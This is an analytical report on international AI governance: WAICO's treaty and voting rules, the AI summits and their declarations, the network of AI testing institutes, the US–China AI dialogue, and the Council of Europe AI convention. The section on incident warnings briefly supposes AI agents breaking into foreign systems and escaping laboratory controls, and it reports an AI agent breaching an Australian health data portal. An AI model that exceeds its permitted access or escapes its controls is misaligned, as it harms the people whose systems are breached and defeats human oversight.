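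It is unclear whether a third state has followed. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. After approving the agreement at home, each state must also notify the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's official records, here China's. The Russian decree instructed the foreign ministry to send that notice. Unless another government has consented with less publicity, the agreement still needs at least one more ratification.

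### What the agreement provides

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has published a commentary on the agreement. These are the main provisions he describes:

| Articles | Subject | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Purpose | Civilian AI only: wider access, training, common standards, joint research, open-source development and links with the UN's work |
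| 5 and 6 | Organs | A Council, which takes decisions and elects its chair, and a Secretariat |
| 7 | Voting | Two thirds of all members must attend; the Council seeks consensus, and if that fails needs two thirds of those present and voting |
| 9 | Money | Annual contributions by class, outside contributions and income from projects |
| 10 | Membership | Open to all states, with the Council approving applications |
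| 15 | Entry into force | Three ratifications |
| 17 | Withdrawal | Written notice of at least one year; existing obligations continue |

None of the functions in Article 3 involves testing frontier systems, inspecting companies or limiting what anyone builds. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could still produce binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then struggle to exclude WAICO from its own discussions. This looks optimistic, because Article 3 provides for aligning rules and building consensus on policy, and governments that joined for training and technology may not want to accept binding rules from Shanghai.

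The agreement sets no conditions for membership, such as a commitment to democracy or human rights, but an applicant needs the Council's approval. If all 38 signatories join and attend, 13 of them could keep a state out by voting against it.

The Council may move from consensus to a vote only after "every effort has been exhausted". If the chair decides when that point has come, he or she could keep a dispute in negotiation for months or bring it to a vote the same day. Magliveras notes that the agreement does not describe the chair's powers, which the Council will presumably settle in its rules of procedure. The agreement does require members to consider fair geographical distribution when they elect the chair, which should make it harder for one region to keep the post.

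WAICO's Council will base each member's annual contribution on its contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras cannot see why the drafters chose this model. One advantage may be that most states already have a class, so the Council doesn't have to negotiate a scale from scratch. Unlike at the IMF, members that contribute more don't get more votes.

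Leaving is legally easy, since a member only has to give a year's notice and pay what it owes. It would lose its place in joint projects and its say in the Council, but China could keep supplying it under a separate deal, and anyone can download open-source models. A threat to leave is therefore believable, though one small state's departure would hardly hurt the others. Several departures at once would do more damage, because China presents WAICO as a broad international organisation and needs members to support that claim.

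### How few votes can decide

In Magliveras's account, all members' votes carry equal weight. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024) found in *Voting rights in treaties* that treaties typically give each member state one vote, so this rule follows normal practice.

The quorum and the two-thirds rule together determine how few members can take a decision. Suppose all 29 original signatories join. Two thirds of 29 is 19.3, so at least 20 must attend. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs two thirds of 20, or 13.3, which in practice means 14. The same calculation for other sizes gives these results:

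| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes | Absences that prevent a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower minimums of 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three members. He doesn't show his calculation, but he appears to have rounded down. Thirteen votes out of 20 is 65 percent, slightly less than two thirds, and one vote out of two is only half.

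His figures would be right if one of the members present abstained. If WAICO, like the UN General Assembly, does not count abstentions as votes, an abstaining member counts towards the quorum but not towards the total from which the Council calculates two thirds. If one of 20 members present abstains, 13 of the remaining 19 votes are enough, and if one of two abstains, the other decides alone. In a Council of 38 with only the required 26 members present, eight abstentions reduce the votes needed from 18 to 12, less than a third of the membership.

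A government that dislikes a Chinese proposal but does not want to oppose it openly would therefore help it pass by attending and abstaining. Staying away could work better if enough others did the same, since the Council cannot decide anything when 13 of its 38 members are absent. Thirteen votes against would also defeat a proposal if every member attended. Such low minimums are unlikely to matter often, because members who care about a question will usually attend and vote.

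The figures for three members matter more, because WAICO can start work at that size. If the first three are China, Russia and one other state, China and Russia can pass whatever they agree on. Magliveras warns that the organisation might then amount to a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat its purpose. The other two members could also outvote China.

The Council has to adopt financial regulations, set the scale of contributions and approve new members, and it will presumably write its own rules of procedure. The first members would make these decisions, so a signatory that wants a say in them has a good reason to ratify early. China could avoid leaving them to a small group by waiting for more ratifications before the first meeting, which would also make the results easier for later members to accept.

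### Where China's influence lies

If all 38 signatories join and vote, each will need 25 others to vote with it to pass anything. By Penrose's measure of voting power, China would cast the deciding vote about 1.3 percent of the time, as often as Togo or any other member, so it could dominate WAICO only by means other than its vote.

China has some of its influence because it started WAICO, which Magliveras describes as something that one state devised and has so far carried out. The state that drafts a text decides what the others have to argue against, and China's priorities of access, capacity-building and openness to all states appear throughout the agreement. China will also host the Secretariat. Secretariats prepare papers and organise meetings, and a host government can help with buildings, staff and local contacts. Who appoints the head of the Secretariat, and how many of its staff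 are Chinese, may therefore matter more to smaller members than the voting rule.

China could also gain influence through funding. Article 9 allows WAICO to supplement members' contributions with money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided that the Council approves it and it does not distort the organisation's purposes. A company could still pay for a project that uses its own products, because wider access to AI is one of those purposes. Members could refuse the money, but a young organisation with a small budget will find that hard, especially if the project benefits some of them. The rule does not favour Chinese companies, but they have the most obvious interest in supporting an organisation based in Shanghai.

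Technology is probably China's greatest advantage. Its core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025, according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* by Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC. One of WAICO's functions is to run a platform that matches supply and demand among members, and China will be the main supplier in most fields. When Li announced the organisation in 2025, China's offer included training, research partnerships and open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

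Other members have their own commercial hopes. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian AI in foreign markets. Kazakhstan mainly wants to learn from others and narrow the technological gap. A buyer in that position can gain a lot from WAICO and still become dependent on it. If members agree on technical standards that suit the systems they already use, changing supplier later will cost more.

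A weaker member's response to this depends on its alternatives. Magliveras mentions no rule against joining other AI bodies or buying from companies elsewhere. A large country such as Brazil or Indonesia can ask several suppliers for better terms, and can do the same inside WAICO with some confidence. A small country with only one realistic offer lacks that leverage, but it can join with others. Thirteen members that agreed in advance to vote together could block anything the rest proposed. They could ask for training places or lower contributions in return for their support, and China would have reason to listen because an open defeat in Shanghai would embarrass it.

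### Building a rival body

States that dislike an institution's rules can try to change them from inside, move the matter to another institution, or build a new one. In 2014 the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane named the last option "competitive regime creation", in which a dissatisfied coalition sets up a new body to challenge the rules of an established one. The new body gives its members a better alternative if bargaining with the old one fails. The established members may then offer concessions to keep the others involved, but they have little reason to if the new body attracts only states they never expected to admit.

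Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, apply this idea to China's proposal. They argue that Western-led AI bodies admit states that already share certain values, whereas WAICO asks only that a member be a sovereign state. To test whether this made the proposal distinctive, they compared 15 AI governance bodies and instruments. They scored how open each was on a scale from 0 to 1 and gave a point for each of five features: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on various principles, and combined five of these into a single number:

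orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A positive result means more emphasis on sovereignty and development, and a negative one more on rights and safety. Some of their results were:

| Body or instrument | Orientation | Openness of membership | Features in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
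| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's own 2023 declaration combine universal membership with a clear emphasis on sovereignty and development. The BRICS group of emerging economies shares this emphasis but limits its membership. The UN bodies have universal membership but balance development against human rights.

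The gap is narrower than this conclusion suggests. UNESCO's recommendation is as open as China's 2023 declaration and has the same top score for attention to the global divide in AI. Its orientation score is only half a point lower, the smallest difference a single principle can make, so a slightly more generous reading of one passage would have made the two scores equal. The study also leaves out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with almost universal membership that works on digital access. It excludes the union as a technical agency without a general role in AI governance, but does not score it to check.

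The study acknowledges other limits. The coders did not test whether different people would give the same scores, and the 15 cases are a small share of the more than a hundred institutions in the field. The coders also scored WAICO from statements of intent, which tend to be broader than the negotiated texts they used for several other cases.

Most importantly, the study dates from June 2026, a month before the treaty, so WAICO's score of one point for its features is out of date. The treaty provides for all five features, although a secretariat and a budget will make little difference until the organisation starts work.

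The treaty also allows an early check of three predictions by Guey and colleagues. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries, to set no political conditions for entry, and to share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group launched in 2020 around human rights and democratic values. The first two predictions have been correct so far. The third looks broadly correct, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both groups. All three were fairly safe predictions, because China had already said whom it wanted to help and whom it would admit.

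It is less clear whether WAICO is a rival. At one point Guey and colleagues say it is best understood as competitive regime creation, but they later find that the evidence better fits a different role, in which WAICO helps developing countries agree on a position and take it to larger forums. The second view seems more convincing now that the agreement exists, because Article 3 commits WAICO to work towards convergence with the UN process. China has also been winning votes at the UN and has no obvious need to replace it. If there is a rivalry, it is with the Western groups that China could not join or did not help to design.

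WAICO could still change the politics of the UN. Its 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the General Assembly and would have great power there if they always voted together. Magliveras cites the suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. But the signatories would first have to agree among themselves. Brazil, Iran and Serbia have very different relations with the West, and governments that want cheap technology from China may not want to vote with it on everything else.

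Supporters emphasise inclusion. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading international institution for AI. For states that had no part in earlier initiatives, an equal vote and a low contribution are improvements.

Sceptics focus more on China's motives. PYMNTS's *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the agreement as a significant step by Beijing to institutionalise its influence over the rules for new technologies. Both sides could be right, since China can gain influence by giving other countries something they want.

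Magliveras thinks that WAICO's future will be uncertain if few states ratify the agreement or join later, and that some members may then consider leaving. Signing has required little of these governments, but ratification will commit them to annual payments before they know how much they will owe, what powers the chair will have or who will run the Secretariat.

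## AI summits, the network of AI institutes and the US–China dialogue: agreement without votes

WAICO's Council can vote if negotiation fails. Governments also discuss AI in forums that have no voting rules: a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023, a network of government institutes that test AI systems, and a dialogue that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. No treaty created any of these, and a government that dislikes a result can leave its name off it.

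### Drafting until enough states accept

The host of a summit circulates a draft declaration, governments comment, and the host revises it until enough will sign. Suppose declarations are rated from 0 to 10 by how demanding they are, and five states will accept levels up to 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 respectively. A draft at level 5 gets three signatures, one at level 3 gets four, and one at level 2 gets all five. Under strict consensus, the least willing state would limit everyone to level 2, but a summit host can publish at level 5 without the other two signatures.

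Refusing to sign a summit declaration is therefore a protest rather than a veto. It comes close to a veto only if the host badly wants that state's signature, for instance because the leading AI companies are based there. Governments may also object to a text for being too weak, as Britain did in Paris, whereas the example assumes that they object only when a text is too strong.

Much of the bargaining over a summit declaration ends before the leaders arrive. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU member states began voting on whether to endorse the Paris declaration on 5 February 2025, extended the deadline twice and finished on the evening of 6 February, with every delegation in favour. The summit opened on 10 February. The text sent to delegations on 7 February, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence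 for People and the Planet* (2025), had only a minor change to its title. By then, a government that wanted substantially different wording probably had little choice but to sign or refuse.

### Paris and New Delhi

The United States, China and Britain all signed the declaration of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China did not sign the ministers' statement at the second, in Seoul in May 2024. China signed the statement at the third, in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

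France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, which drew participants from more than 100 countries, according to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada describes an approach meant to make AI "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe". The statement's priorities included wider access, avoiding market concentration, making AI sustainable for people and the planet, and better coordination of international governance. A note limited the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

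Counts of the signatories vary. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) gives 58 countries, Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, including China. Some governments may have signed after the first list came out.

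The United States and Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. A British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. A softer text might have satisfied the Americans but would not have addressed Britain's stated complaint. Britain may also have wanted to stay close to the new American administration, but we cannot tell from its explanation.

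Neither refusal stopped the declaration. A year later, however, both governments signed the next one, in New Delhi, along with China and the EU, as Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, reports. The wording had changed in ways that made it easier for the United States to accept:

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | Refused | Signed |
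| China and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Environment | AI "sustainable for people and the planet" | Energy-efficient AI systems |
| Concentration and access | Avoid market concentration; wider access | Democratise AI resources |
| Governance between states | Promote coordination in international governance | Voluntary cooperation that respects national sovereignty |

Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes the New Delhi declaration's seven themes, which include skills, access, trustworthy systems, science and economic growth, but not human rights or market concentration. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* calls the principles voluntary, and ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts sovereignty in its headline. Making AI "energy-efficient" takes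 much the same engineering as making it "sustainable", but a government opposed to climate policy can more comfortably sign a declaration that says "energy-efficient".

Refusing to sign in Paris seems to have worked, though only a year later. India had co-chaired the Paris summit, so it knew which governments had refused before it began its own draft. But India had its own reasons to emphasise access and growth, and it might have written much the same text if everyone had signed in Paris. The United States had little to lose by signing in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation there, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. It took the same position at the UN.

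The softer text brought more signatures. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gives 91. The declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than many people had expected, and the organisers may have used the extra day to win signatures. Some participants had hoped the summit would help middle powers keep the benefits of AI from going mainly to American and Chinese companies. Fortune reports that the week produced large investments but few binding commitments, and that some of these participants left with mixed feelings. Governments that cared about the Paris language on market concentration had given it up to get an American signature on a non-binding document.

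### The network of institutes

The Seoul summit also led to a permanent working group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement in Seoul on cooperating in the science of AI safety, and officials met in San Francisco in November 2024 to start the network. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. An AI safety institute is a government team that tests advanced AI systems and develops methods for testing them. Some founding members did not yet have one.

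The network cannot require anyone to test a system or publish a result. Its four areas of work, set out in its mission statement, were research, testing, common guidance, and the inclusion of countries at different levels of development. The United States was the first chair. The opening meeting concentrated on AI-generated content, testing general-purpose models, and assessing the risks of advanced systems.

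In practice, members that offer to do the work strongly influence the agenda. A few institutes can design a test and invite the rest, and a member that isn't interested can stay out without stopping them, whereas a declaration needs wording that every signatory accepts. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, in which they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model partly to learn why different teams get different results from the same system.

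The American government changed course after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. That June the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the centre would assess risks to national security, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The United States therefore still wanted tests, but did not want them to lead to foreign rules for its companies.

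In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and describes the technical work the members already shared. The change suited the American government, but it isn't clear that the Americans had to force it on anyone. Britain had already dropped "safety" in February 2025, when it renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute.

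The other members kept the joint testing. A government that opposes regulation can accept this work because measuring what a model does doesn't commit anyone to a response. Regulators can still use the results. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and accepted methods will make that requirement easier to enforce. Members can therefore support the same test for different reasons, and the network doesn't have to decide which of them is right.

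Smaller members gain most when they contribute something the larger ones lack. Singapore has no frontier AI company, but its institute helped lead the first exercise and a later one that tested models in ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili. The testers found that safeguards generally worked somewhat less well outside English. That result is useful to Kenya, the only African founding member, where many people will use these systems in Kiswahili. Kenyan officials would otherwise have to rely on developers' own tests or pay for new ones.

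These gains depend on having staff. A member that cannot spare a few engineers belongs to the network but has little effect on what it does, much as Zambia had a vote at the UN but lacked the money to take part in the Dialogue. Membership also gives Kenya no right to see a model before its release. Developers and the governments with the closest ties to them decide who gets that access.

### A dialogue with two names

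The United States and China announced their own AI dialogue when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that both leaders had agreed to use this term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Xinhua announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" (*Urgent*, 2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue.

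The governments also differed on which meeting was the first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had held the first one during trade talks in New York. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the US administration described the November talks as the first.

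Neither disagreement has stopped the talks, since each government can publish its own account. But separate accounts could cause trouble once the talks turn to substance. The two sides agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. If they published different definitions of an incident, each could think the other had broken the arrangement.

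On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese officials seem to have wanted a more formal system. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators and proposed common categories of risk, deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them, in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

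On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when an incident is serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

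### What happened in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

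Bessent described a more specific result in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese version is broader and vaguer. According to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so each government can decide for itself what counts as a major operation and how much a human has to do.

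Even so, the subject was one that larger bodies have avoided. The Paris declaration and the UN panel both exclude military uses of AI, which the United States and China might find easier to discuss between themselves.

In October China's foreign ministry would not tell reporters when the officials' separate exchange would take place. Taiwan's *United Daily News* later reported that the two governments had confirmed a date of 27 November. The leaders spoke in Shenzhen within the promised time, but it is not clear whether the officials met as planned.

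### Two members, two vetoes

In a body with two members, a majority requires both, so each has a veto even if the rules don't mention one. By Coleman's two measures, if each side is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, the United States can block every proposal that would otherwise pass. By changing its vote, it can pass only one in three of those that would otherwise fail, because China opposes the other two. The same is true for China, however far ahead or behind it is in AI.

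| Members and rule | Share of passing proposals a member can stop | Share of failing proposals it can rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, majority or unanimity | 1 | 1/3 |
| Three members, majority | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three members, unanimity | 1 | 1/7 |

If the two powers admitted a third state with a vote, they would lose either their vetoes or much of their chance of agreeing on anything. The figures assume random voting, which isn't how real governments vote, but they help explain why two rivals might prefer to keep everyone else out.

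The United States and China are less equal outside the talks. Both can keep building AI if the dialogue fails, but the United States also controls China's access to some of the best chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted that access further, including through overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China objected but still held the meeting. Because the first AI talks took place within trade negotiations, China could also ask for concessions on tariffs or chips in return for agreement on AI.

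Competition limits what either side would accept. In VOA's report on the incident channel, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He thinks the modest results in September may be near the most the relationship can support. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan says Trump felt free to talk at all partly because he was confident in the American lead, but considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

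### Which warnings a government would send

An incident channel asks less of the two governments than limits on AI would, and sometimes a government would send a warning purely out of self-interest. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company by accident. If China takes the intrusion for an attack, it may retaliate. A warning lowers that risk but reveals something embarrassing or secret. The United States gains by sending it when

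reduction in the chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation > cost of disclosure

If retaliation would do a government 100 units of harm and disclosure would do 5, a warning that cuts the chance of retaliation by 10 percentage points prevents 10 units of expected harm and is worth sending. If the same agent escapes its controls inside an American laboratory and China is unlikely to notice, a warning might cut the chance by only 1 percentage point. It would then prevent only 1 unit of expected harm, less than disclosure would do, and a government that considers only this calculation would stay silent.

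A voluntary channel should therefore work best for accidents that cross the border and that the other side would find anyway. The researcher Christopher LaRoche was considering such a case when he wrote that it was unclear how either government could currently assure the other that it was not attacking. The channel would be much less reliable for near misses inside a company, though reports of these could teach the other side more about preventing the next accident. Yuyuan Tantian's proposal for deadlines and consequences would address that problem, but each government would have to agree to penalties against itself.

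Limits on training or releasing frontier models would be harder still, because each side could gain by breaking them while the other complied. Bessent has said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. A government that believes this will want more than an unwritten promise before it slows its own companies.

### What the excluded states can do

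One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health data portal in 2026, but Australia has no part in the US–China dialogue. The American chip rules can also affect countries that host data centres with Chinese customers, and those countries have no say in the dialogue either.

An excluded government can require companies that sell AI in its market to report incidents to it. A large market such as the EU can probably enforce this, while a small state would do better to act with its neighbours. Australia can also ask for test results and common reporting methods through the network of institutes, since the United States belongs to it. China does not belong to the network, so a state worried about Chinese systems would have to ask Beijing directly or raise the matter at the UN or in WAICO.

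China offers these states some support. Its foreign ministry said after the September summit that the UN should have a central role in AI governance, and Yuyuan Tantian wanted more countries to be heard in the discussion. But the United States can veto any change to the dialogue, including admitting observers. China also accepted a two-party arrangement while calling for a wider one, which makes it harder to judge how much it would give up for these states.

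### Surviving disagreement

These forums have survived disputes that might have broken a stricter body. The United States and Britain refused to sign one declaration but signed the next. The United States stayed in the network of institutes after it turned against much of the language of AI safety, and its dialogue with China continued despite new chip restrictions. In each case, staying involved required very little of the dissatisfied government, which could ignore whatever it disliked.

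Weak obligations are probably only part of the reason no member has formally left these forums. The network does work its members find useful, and both the United States and China have a reason to avoid a war started by a software accident. The forums are also young, and the US–China dialogue had existed for only two months when its leaders met in Shenzhen, so a few years without a formal departure is weak evidence that they will last.

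Because participants can stay without giving up much, it is also hard to tell how committed a signatory is. When 88 governments and organisations endorse voluntary principles, their endorsement does not show which of them would accept an inspection or delay a profitable model. The network has gone further by having members run tests together, which requires a government to at least supply people and results. For the US–China dialogue, an early sign of commitment would be a rule in each country requiring companies to report serious incidents, because without one neither government can be sure it will know of an incident to warn the other about.

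## The Council of Europe AI convention: concessions to states that might not sign

The summits and the US–China dialogue left governments free to ignore whatever they disliked. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, set out to write legally binding rules on AI. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires the states that join to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiators weakened the duties concerning private companies, largely so that the United States could sign. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified the convention, which was not in force as of late October 2026.

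### Influence without a vote

The Council of Europe's Committee on AI negotiated the convention from 2022 to March 2024. Each of the 46 member states had a vote. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists eleven other states that took part without a vote: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China, India and Russia were absent.

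The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiated for the EU's 27 members, which had more than half of the votes. But it shared control of the agenda with the United States, which had no vote. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, finds that the two dominated the talks and shaped the main provisions.

A majority could settle the convention's wording but could not make any state sign it. If the United States did not sign, it could carry on under its own laws. The other governments had more to lose from its absence, because most of the leading AI companies are American.

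The EU could also give way without weakening its own rules. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers companies directly, and a looser convention would not change that. The Commission and eight EU members, including Germany, France and Spain, thought wide membership mattered more than an ambitious text. Hoxtell reports that European negotiators accepted flexible wording in exchange for a more global treaty. The concession therefore mainly hurt people in countries without an AI law, which a stricter convention might have required to pass one.

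American negotiators also had a good reason to refuse concessions. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain from being unable to concede, because the other side knows that pressure won't work. His argument seems to fit this case, although a government can exaggerate how little its legislature would accept.

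On national security, the EU was the side with less freedom to compromise. The United States wanted the convention to cover AI used for national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU member states had just insisted on excluding such uses from the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include them in the convention. The United States eventually gave in. In both disputes, the side that could point to a limit set at home got its way, though the EU's 27 votes may also have helped in this one.

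### The dispute over private companies

The first draft, from June 2022, covered AI activities "undertaken by public or private actors". It defined the providers and users of AI systems and gave the people affected specific rights, including access to records and review by a human. A revised version in February 2023 kept most of this. There had been little real negotiation by then, because the Commission had deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022.

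Serious negotiations began in spring 2023, and the draft of July 2023 no longer regulated companies directly or contained the list of specific rights. Meta, Microsoft and IBM had sent representatives to the talks, but Hoxtell notes that private-sector attendance at the plenary meetings dropped considerably after this draft came out. Companies seem to have concluded that they had less at stake.

The remaining dispute was over whether the convention would cover companies by default. The United States wanted an opt-in, under which the convention would apply to companies only if a state chose to include them. The proposal made an exception for companies working on behalf of public agencies, which American policy already covered. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the proposal, but of the four countries only Britain had a vote.

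The Commission wanted an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. Its officials argued that AI could threaten people's rights whoever used it, and that a treaty limited to governments would do too little. An opt-out would also have forced the United States to announce that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. The United States avoided this embarrassment under the final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) adopted that May, but it did not get a complete exemption.

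| Version | What applies to companies by default | What a state may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in, favoured by the United States | Nothing, unless they act for public authorities | To apply the convention to them |
| Opt-out, favoured by the Commission | The convention's full duties | To exempt them |
| Final Article 3 | The state must "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities | To apply the full duties or take "other appropriate measures" |

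Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, and he is right that no state has to apply the full duties to companies. But every state must address private AI in some way that conforms with the convention's "object and purpose", so doing nothing would break the treaty. A state that issued voluntary guidelines could at least argue that it was complying, and the convention has no court to decide whether it was.

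When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare which route it has chosen. It can change the declaration at any time. A government that starts with the full duties could therefore switch to weaker measures without leaving the convention, and a cautious government could start with weak measures and strengthen them later.

The exception for national security is broader. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. Research on systems not yet available for use is also mostly exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A frontier AI company could therefore do much of its pre-release work outside the convention's scope.

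### Who could enter the drafting group

Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities, industry and other organisations took part in the process, but governments kept them out of the drafting group. The group's documents were confidential, so the organisations could not easily consult their members about them. The organisations could comment on the drafts that the committee circulated, but they usually had little time to do so and often had to repeat their comments in plenary to make sure governments had noticed them.

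Governments said the closed group was faster and more candid, and complained that earlier leaks had made negotiation harder. Hoxtell considers the exclusion of civil society contrary to the committee's terms of reference, which called for its meaningful participation. The Commission and the United States both accepted the exclusion, so the groups that most wanted strict rules on companies were absent when governments negotiated those rules.

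AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated decisions, warned that leaving companies out of the convention would "send a dangerous signal". Other critics argued that most risks to rights come from the private sector. Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted enforceable rights, independent oversight and bans on some uses of AI.

Civil society campaigners won some changes. Article 16 requires parties to assess the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and campaigners helped to secure the reference to international law in the national security exception. They could persuade governments but could not threaten to withhold a signature. The United States also lacked a vote, but it had leverage because the other governments wanted it to join.

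### Joining, deciding and leaving

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts at the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

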